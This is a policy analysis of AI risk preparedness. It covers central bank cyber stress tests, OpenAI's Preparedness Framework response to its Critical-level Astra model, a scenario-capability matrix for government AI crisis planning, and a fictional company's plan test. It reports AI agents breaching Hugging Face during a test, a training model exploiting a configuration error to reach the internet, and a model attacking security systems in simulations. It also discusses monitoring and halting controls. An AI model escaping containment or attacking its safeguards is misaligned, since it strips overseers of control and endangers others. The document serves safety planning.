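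The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns of rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of providers. According to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026), the ECB says that AI can give attackers an advantage by automating their work and finding flaws faster. In July the Bank of England had left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

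European Union rules also give supervisors a record of incidents without relying on firms to volunteer for a stress test. Dagens PS reports that financial firms filed almost 5,500 reports of serious IT incidents between January 2025 and the end of September 2026, more than 4,000 of them from banks. These include ordinary failures, so the total doesn't measure how much harm AI has caused. But if supervisors recorded causes and recovery times each month, they could see whether rushed patches were causing more outages or firms were taking longer to recover, and choose a more severe test without waiting for a crisis.

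Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has also asked for harder tests internationally. He chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across the major economies. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August he urged institutions and technology companies to prepare for several firms failing at once or for a shared technology failing. A British test can include the failure of a foreign cloud provider, but regulators in several countries may have to work together to find out how quickly that provider could recover.

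### When AI shares fall

The Bank also studies a separate scenario in which investors decide that AI companies will earn less than they had hoped, the companies' share prices fall, and the damage spreads through investments and loans. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports that a sharp fall could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points. This figure does not include harm from AI-enabled hacking, for which the three cyber scenarios give no number.

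Some of that risk appeared in the autumn. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that worries about technology companies had reduced major share indices by about 4 to 6 per cent over three months, with little effect on other markets so far. A fall of that size is too mild for a stress test, and a bank cannot judge from investors' losses whether its payment system could survive an attack.

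The Bank also uses system-wide exploratory scenarios for financial markets, to examine how different institutions react to the same shock and how their reactions affect one another. One fund can sell its shares with little effect, but if hundreds sell on the same day, prices fall further and force others to sell. The current exercise covers private markets, where companies raise money away from public exchanges. CORST might show that a bank can restore its computers in time, while the system-wide exercise shows that its borrowers can't repay their loans.

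A sudden gain in AI capability could raise the share price of the company that achieved it while hurting companies whose products it threatens to replace. The Bank of England says AI developments had already led investors to reassess software businesses in early 2026. A new model could therefore cause loan losses at a bank that lends heavily to software companies while also helping criminals attack the bank's systems. Such a bank would need to test whether it could pay for emergency repairs while those losses were reducing its capital.

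## OpenAI's safety thresholds when a model reached the highest level

The Bank of England started writing AI scenarios after the jump in hacking ability. OpenAI already had a plan with triggers, and its own models set them off in February and September 2026. The plan required OpenAI to protect its most dangerous models during development as well as at release, but it didn't specify how. OpenAI worked out much of that in a few weeks that summer.

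The plan consists of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to put a defined safeguard in place if a model reaches a defined capability. Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2035 can agree on the same commitment, because it doesn't require forecasting a date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies also set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are inadequate.

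Forecasts still matter because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes nine months, the developer needs nine months' notice or has to stop and wait. The first version of OpenAI's plan, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), therefore listed forecasting among its tasks.

### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two levels for cybersecurity, and a model reaches a level by meeting either of two conditions.

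| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with tools but no human help |
| Second condition | Removes them by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal |
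| Safeguards | Security controls during development, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use | Sufficient safeguards during development; until OpenAI has specified the standard, "halt further development" |

The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or how well a safeguard must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state the required level of assurance. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but outsiders can't check a pass mark that OpenAI doesn't publish.

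### From February to September

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which, as a precaution, became the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In July OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored access in stages. It also paused, for two weeks, some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

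Astra took no part in the breach, but its test results soon caused concern. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a significant number of tasks were still on hold as of 18 August, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

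On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, just under seven months after the first High model. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

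### Prescribed and improvised responses

The framework gave OpenAI reasons to act before it was certain about Astra, but few instructions.

| Matter | What the framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | When a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls before the formal classification |
| Development | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Paused work that missed the new requirements and continued the rest |
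| Access | Lists limiting access to trusted users as an option | Reserved advanced hacking features for a small group of testers at first |
| Failed safeguards | Review whether they are sufficient | Paused some training for two weeks after the breach |
| Speed of response | Monitor around the clock, with no fixed deadline for stopping a run | Set a target of 30 minutes for an alert and gave staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity |
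| The framework itself | OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical | Promised changes on 18 August and classified Astra under the old definition |

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise to halt, because the framework required a halt only until the company had specified a standard, and its August requirements could count as one. But some of the work those requirements governed continued while OpenAI was still writing them. The framework's appendix gives detailed examples only for High, so outsiders have no earlier standard to compare the August requirements with.

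The breach also exposed a gap at the lower level, High. The framework required protection against a High model's own harmful actions only before large-scale internal use, but the agents broke out during a test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all training and other runs that used tools. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry, where progress has outpaced several safety practices and risks now emerge during development.

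### Who tested Astra?

OpenAI based the classification on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a version with 20 newer flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

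These results are strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra would do as well on others. Choosing the higher level was the cautious decision, since choosing it wrongly would mostly have caused delay and inconvenience.

OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September don't name an outside tester who confirmed the classification. In the August post, the company said it would arrange testing by government agencies and safety organisations. Press coverage doesn't name an outside tester either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, reports the company's own evaluation.

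The clearest outside support came in December, three months after Astra went on sale, when the model succeeded on AISI's hardened range. This result fits the second Critical condition better than anything in OpenAI's September post, although the range had no human defenders.

The evidence on safeguards also came mainly from OpenAI. In tests of attempts to get round the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulations based on the Hugging Face breach, with the production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. These improvements are large, but they don't show how Astra would behave outside the tests. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate it would have considered too low.

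### A rehearsal in February

The framework's first version included safety drills, which *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed as a way to test how well the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. The 2025 version prioritised continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, over drills. Drills can reveal that a safeguard hasn't been written yet, as well as the kind of failure that red-teaming can find.

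Suppose OpenAI had held a drill in February 2026, just after releasing its first High model, and assumed that a Critical one would arrive in seven months. The participants would have found that the framework required OpenAI to halt development until a Critical standard existed. They could then have asked who would write the standard, and by when. OpenAI had promised a review at least once a year, so a model could reach the next level between reviews.

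They would also have had to find computing power for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. If the company's capacity were fixed, monitoring everything would leave about a sixth less for other work. Moving research to isolated systems took weeks, even after a breach made it urgent. Outside testers also needed secure systems, and as of 7 August OpenAI had not yet given them its recommended controls for the riskier tests.

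The seven-month figure comes from hindsight, and a reasonable planner in February might have chosen twelve. A drill that assumed twelve months would have exposed most of the same gaps, though with less urgency. After the Mythos Preview results in April, OpenAI had good reason to repeat the exercise with a shorter interval.

### How early a trigger should be

A planner can calculate where to put a trigger if the capability has a steady doubling time:

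trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(*L*/*D*)

*L* is the number of months needed to build the safeguard and *D* is the doubling time in months. If a 40-hour time horizon would be dangerous, the safeguard takes eight months to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger should be 10 hours. A planner who also wants to allow for a jump worth four months of progress should use 5 hours.

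OpenAI couldn't use this formula directly, because High and Critical are descriptions rather than points on a scale. It could have added a trigger between them, such as the first time a model completed AISI's easier company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this about four months before Astra's classification. The company could have started writing the Critical standard then, instead of waiting for a model that might already need it.

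Early triggers produce more false alarms, so the first action should be one that takes few resources, such as drafting a standard or reserving computers. Halting development can wait for a later trigger with stronger evidence.

### Who can pull the trigger, and who can change it

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, can act without the group, and appoints its members. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it.

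This arrangement allows quick action, and in August OpenAI announced restrictions the day after it reached its conclusion. But the person who can order a pause is also accountable for the lost revenue. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy in 2025 sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors. An organisation can combine the two approaches if a safety officer can impose a short pause immediately and only the board can agree to end it early.

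Companies can also weaken a trigger before it takes effect. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. The policy had promised a pause in development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The change can be defended on safety as well as commercial grounds, because if a careful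 company stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace of development.

The objection is that the exception applies when competition is closest and a company is most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same exception, a close race would release all of them from their promises at once, even if they would all prefer to stop together.

Later events support both sides. OpenAI paused work in August and again in September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that this halt put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI did not know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and says the decision was independent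 of any safety incident. Companies will evidently sometimes slow down without an unconditional promise to do so, but they then decide when and for how long.

Other organisations should write the conditions for relaxing a trigger when they write the trigger itself. A bank that promises to disconnect an AI agent after two unexplained actions should decide in advance who may raise the limit to five, and should not let them raise it on the day the second action occurs.

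### Changes since October

OpenAI has tightened its practice, but its written framework seems to have lagged behind. In August, Constantin (2026) reported the planned revision of the framework in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for the new documents it wanted before each major training run. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

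OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, after the August controls were in place, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The halt that followed showed why such rules need testing. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but staff still have to decide to give the order.

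Outsiders are also getting more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The firms' announced tasks cover alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, so they may not provide a second opinion on the next cyber classification. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

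In December OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Shared thresholds would address Anthropic's worry about being the only developer to stop, if someone enforced them, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI left enforcement unspecified.

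OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so for now a government or customer would have to trust the company's claim that a model was below the threshold.

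## A planning matrix for AI crises

OpenAI's thresholds cover only what the company does when a model becomes dangerous. A government may have to shut down an escaped model or contain an outbreak of an engineered virus. It can't prepare for every crisis AI might cause. It would normally start with the most likely ones, but forecasters disagree too much about AI to rank them. It can instead check each possible preparation against a wide range of scenarios and choose those that help in many.

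### Plans that work in many futures

This approach comes from robust decision making, a method that RAND developed around 2000. A robust plan performs acceptably across many plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with "predict-then-act" planning, in which analysts estimate what will happen and then choose the best plan for it. Predict-then-act planning works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

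Robust decision making starts with the plan:

1. The people responsible agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for what the futures in which it fails have in common.
4. They compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, then repeat the process with the improved plan.

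RAND used the method for a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the best estimate, which the agency counted as failure. The plan failed when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected, all in the same future.

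The analysts then kept the plan's early investments but added a review every five years, with corrective action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage, and this version failed in 25 of the 200 futures. The futures cover a range of assumptions with no estimate of how likely each one is, so these counts aren't probabilities. But they helped the agency win support for the plan, even from customers who doubted climate change.

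### Britain's plans for a pandemic

Britain's planning before COVID-19 shows what can go wrong when a government relies on one scenario. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry, concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 versions, pandemic influenza kills 820,000 people, and a new disease other than influenza kills 200.

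A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, with a worst case of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year. The other scenario, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, never had more than 1,000 deaths, so it would have ranked far lower even if the outbreak had been certain. Given those figures, officials were right to put influenza first, but they chose the scenarios badly. They assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the SARS-like outbreak, so they didn't consider what tracing would require in a pandemic.

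Asking whether the disease is influenza and whether it spreads widely would have exposed the gap. These questions give four combinations, but the assessments covered only widespread influenza and a small outbreak of another disease. COVID-19 was a widespread outbreak of a disease other than influenza. Hallett thinks a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses.

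Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Hallett replies that the cost of preparing is tiny compared with the cost of being unprepared. Hallett knew which disaster had happened, while Hammond's unit had many other risks to consider. Hammond's objection is strongest if every scenario needs its own plan. But a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly would have helped against many diseases, so planners could have justified it without knowing which one was coming.

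### How the matrix works

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. Nobody has a computer model that can simulate an AI crisis thousands of times, so they use written scenarios and human judgement. They make a matrix of scenarios and things a government might need to be able to do, then rate each combination.

The scenarios fall into four classes of threat. Each class has three axes with two possible values.

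| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Few or many have the capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or hasn't started improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone does or doesn't intend the outcome | The actor is or isn't authorised to use AI this way | AI acts alone or needs human approval |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised | Few or many have the capability |
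| AI and cyber | Intended or unintended | Few or many have the capability | AI acts alone or needs human approval |

Three axes with two values each give eight scenarios per class, or 32 across the four classes. The pilot had slightly fewer (28 by one of the paper's counts and 29 by another). Choosing the axes in advance makes it harder for a team to fill the list with whatever worries it most. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, and this skewed later preparations.

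The method reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe, so the list is deliberately harsh. None of the axes measures how fast AI improves. A planner concerned about capability shocks could add one, running from gradual progress to a sudden jump, but this would double the number of scenarios.

The other side of the matrix lists 65 capabilities, by which Mengesha and colleagues mean abilities of a government, not of an AI model. Each combines a function with a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means being able to cut off a model that people are already using. Raters answer five questions about each capability in each scenario:

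| Rating | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Side effects | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe) |

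If the capability isn't applicable, raters leave the other answers blank. They write down their reasons before they give any scores.

### Rating one cell

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers. The capability is containment applied to computing power, which here means ordering cloud companies to switch those servers off. The timeline and ratings below are invented, but the steps follow the paper's procedure.

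- **Day 0:** The model escapes. The government already needs the capability but doesn't know it, so the raters move on to the next point in the timeline.
- **Day 2:** The developer tells the government. All the servers are in the country, and ministers would agree to act. This is the first day on which the government has the need, the knowledge and the reach, so raters judge the capability as if the government used it now.
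- **Day 4:** The copies are still on the same servers.
- **Day 7:** The copies have spread abroad, and a domestic order can stop only some of them.

Switching off the servers on day 2 would stop every copy, so it scores 3 for effectiveness. Nothing else would stop them, so the capability is necessary. Other customers would lose their services for several days, so it scores 2 for side effects.

Deployability is judged at a later date, because a government with more time has a better chance of improvising. Day 4 is the last point before the order becomes less effective. A government with no legal power to give the order and no emergency contacts at the cloud companies probably couldn't arrange both in the two days since it heard about the escape. The capability is therefore not deployable, and the government has to prepare it before a crisis.

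When rating a capability, raters also assume that any capability it relies on is missing and that those needed afterwards are in place. That is why the government in the example hears about the escape from the developer instead of detecting it. This convention keeps ratings consistent, but it can make a capability look worse than it would be in a well-prepared country.

### Five ways to read the same ratings

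A government then chooses a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes. The table applies five of the paper's rules to invented ratings for eight scenarios, two of which threaten humanity's survival. The two capabilities are a crisis team that coordinates the response and the power to switch off servers.

| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Crisis team | Switching off servers |
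|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | At least some effect, without severe side effects | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Decisive-only | A major effect, without severe side effects | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Do-no-harm | At least some effect, costing only money and effort | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Load-bearing | At least some effect, and no substitute | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's survival | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

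The crisis team helps a little in every scenario, so it ranks first under the no-regret rule. Switching off servers is useful in only three scenarios, but these include the two most severe, so it ranks first under the worst-case rule. The ratings are the same under both rules, and people who disagree about which rule to use can at least see which choices depend on it. If a capability ranked first under all five rules, they could start preparing it without agreeing on a rule.

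### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries led under nearly every rule, but the decisive-only rule reversed the order. On these ratings, coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends them. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in about one of the 28 scenarios (4 per cent), while cutting off a deployed model passed in about nine (32 per cent), the highest share.

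The agreement between the other four rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because they all accept partly effective capabilities. This favours a capability that helps a little in most scenarios. The only rule with a stricter requirement produced a different winner.

The raters thought governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. They found existing institutions better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises than in the other two classes. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 capabilities were indispensable at once. If each of the 12 independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all would work would be 28 per cent. In one power-concentration scenario, about winning a race to build advanced AI, none was indispensable, perhaps because an emergency response is the wrong way to deal with that problem.

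The pilot can't show which capabilities a government should buy. The same small team compiled the scenarios and rated the capabilities, without a panel of outside experts. Including the other 52 capabilities could change the order, and one different rating could double a score of 4 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative. They also found that every scenario could occur in at least two of GO-Science's five worlds for 2030, although few fitted Slow Burn.

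Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would be available in an emergency. The best support for these steps comes from outside the pilot, in research they cite by the British think tank Chatham House. It found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

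A full 65 × 28 matrix would have 1,820 cells. One rater spending half an hour on each cell would need about 900 hours. That is a lot for a team with no direct funding but not for a government. Keeping the ratings current would be much harder, since a new model could make some of them wrong within months.

### When to look again

The matrix shows what to prepare but not when. On timing, Sarma and colleagues advise using forecasts to structure scenarios, following the example of defence planners, who prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend investments that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, and forums for international coordination.

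Different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what a model can do in tests before its release. Help for workers can wait for signs such as job losses, but governments need years to set up the retraining and benefit systems that would deliver it. Besides their trigger based on software projects, Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

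Elsewhere, though, they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy, and people argue about what each one means. The two positions are compatible if a trigger starts a review but does not dictate the response. But a review is easy to postpone, so the plan should set a deadline and name the person who must hold it.

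Language models drafted most of the study and sometimes cited papers that didn't exist, which the human researchers had to correct. The study's recommendations overlap with the pilot's coordination measures, but they are not independent evidence that those measures work, because the study synthesises existing work.

Sarma and colleagues also note that being unprepared could be disastrous, while preparing too early mostly wastes money. But they acknowledge that the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending, and that money set aside for unlikely crises isn't available for present ones. They therefore favour measures that help in many scenarios, though this doesn't settle how much a government should spend.

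### Can planners avoid probabilities?

A finance ministry could object that a limited budget forces it to estimate probabilities. If it can afford only one of two preparations, and each helps in a different crisis, it has to decide which crisis matters more. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss a version of this argument by the philosopher John Broome. Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities, but recommends using best guesses for them and choosing the policy with the highest expected value.

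Leaving out the probabilities may also only hide them, because the share of scenarios in which a capability passes equals its chance of passing if every scenario is equally likely. A team could raise the score for switching off servers by adding more scenarios in which models escape. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry about robustness in general, though they think it may have an answer. Mengesha and colleagues concede that using no weights is "a stance and not neutrality".

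Their method does allow weights. Instead of counting scenarios, a planner can calculate

weighted score = Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ

where *w*ₛ is the weight of scenario *s*, *p*ₛ is 1 if the capability passes in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights add up to 1. Mengesha and colleagues warn that this brings back the problem of prediction. But a planner can vary the weights to see whether the choice changes, without having to settle on one set.

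RAND did something similar when Congress was deciding in 2007 whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions. The two that mattered most were the probability of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Lempert and colleagues report that renewal saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both, so Congress didn't have to agree on how likely such an attack was.

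The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a government can afford either a disease-testing network or the power and staff to switch off servers. If a crisis comes, it will be either an outbreak, in which the network would prevent £2 billion of harm, or an escaped model, in which switching off servers would prevent £18 billion. If the chance that the crisis is an escape is *p*, switching off servers is the better choice when

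18*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10 per cent.

Experts whose estimates range from 15 to 40 per cent can still agree on what to do about the servers. If their estimates range from 5 to 20 per cent, the disagreement affects the decision, and it is worth paying forecasters to study that one question.

This calculation needs estimates of harm in pounds, which the matrix doesn't contain. The matrix's effectiveness scale has only three points, and a 3 in a national emergency counts the same as a 3 in a global catastrophe unless the rule separates them. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the ratings can be used to rank capabilities but not to divide a budget between them. A government could reasonably use the matrix alone to justify naming a lead institution, which costs little. Before it spends billions on a testing network, it should estimate the costs and benefits and check how far the probabilities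 would have to change to reverse the decision.

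## A worked test for one company

Larkfield is a fictional firm with 400 employees that writes and maintains software for other businesses. Its three-year plan starts in January 2027. Every figure about Larkfield, including the forecasts it collects, is invented, but a real company could test its plan the same way. Larkfield's managers list what the plan assumes about AI, pick a shock, trace its effects, choose a pass mark, run the test, find the breaking point, estimate the cost of a remedy and set triggers.

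### What the plan assumes

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that RAND developed for the US Army. Planners start with an existing plan and look for assumptions whose failure would force them to change it significantly. Dewar's later book on the method, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn it. Assumptions that are both are the most likely to cause nasty surprises.

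Larkfield has revenue of £48 million a year, a surplus of £200,000 a month and £9 million in cash. Its managers find six assumptions about AI.

| Assumption (all figures invented) | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients will keep paying today's prices for routine programming, worth £19.2 million a year | Yes | Yes |
| About 30 software flaws a month will need fixing, and the security team can fix 40 | Yes | Yes |
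| The 36 junior programmers due to start in April will earn more than they cost | Yes | Yes |
| AI tools will save £1.5 million in 2029 | Yes | Yes, if progress slows |
| Clients will still want people to manage large projects | Yes | Less so |
| Larkfield's AI supplier will stay in business | No, because Larkfield can switch within a month | Yes |

The most dangerous assumptions may be missing from the list because nobody noticed making them. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 took a rising economy for granted. The head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar recommends showing the list to people who didn't write the plan. At Larkfield, a client reads it and asks how quickly the firm could find more security staff. The managers had assumed they could do so at once, but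 they find it would take three months.

There is little evidence that the method improves results. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. But the list takes Larkfield only a day or two, and it has already exposed the three-month delay.

### How large should the shock be?

Larkfield's managers compare three ways to estimate the size of the shock. The simplest is to use the largest past departure from the trend. In hacking, that is probably Claude Mythos Preview, which was roughly 11 months ahead of AISI's trend, with a plausible range of 7 to 21 months.

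However, the history is short, and the next jump may be bigger than any so far. If a planner has one figure for each of *n* past years, and next year is no different in kind, the chance that next year's figure will be the highest yet is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With four years of data, that is 20 per cent. A planner who had used this guide in March 2026 would have chosen too mild a shock for April. Any error in the original measurement also carries over into the guide, and AISI's tests could not measure Mythos Preview precisely because it was too capable.

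Other technologies have a much longer record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new data point, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years early the result arrived. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by two a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

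AI Impacts counted jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 39 |
| Robust only | 20 | 14 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. On average, each trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this rate as a loose upper bound, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

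*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, tries to avoid that bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guessed that closer study would confirm about four as large and robust. He estimated the yearly chance of such a jump at about 1 per cent for technologies that have one at some point, and 0.1 per cent for technologies in general. The agreement with AI Impacts is reassuring but weak evidence, since Sempere relied on quick personal judgements. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the two studies had eight technologies in common. Sempere had thought nearly all of them plausible cases of a big jump, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three.

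A more serious problem for Larkfield is that both studies count only jumps much larger than those that could ruin a three-year plan. AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend. On AISI's trend, which doubles every 4.7 months, a model that far ahead would have a time horizon nearly 50 million times the trend value. Mythos Preview was far below that, so AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it. AI Impacts also didn't count AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, which was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

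The rate also depends on whether we count years or data points. AI Impacts found that 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, robust jumps. If a field produces six new data points a year, that implies a yearly chance of about 8 per cent, 80 times the figure from counting years. The assumed shape of the trend also matters. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve that fits the earlier data better.

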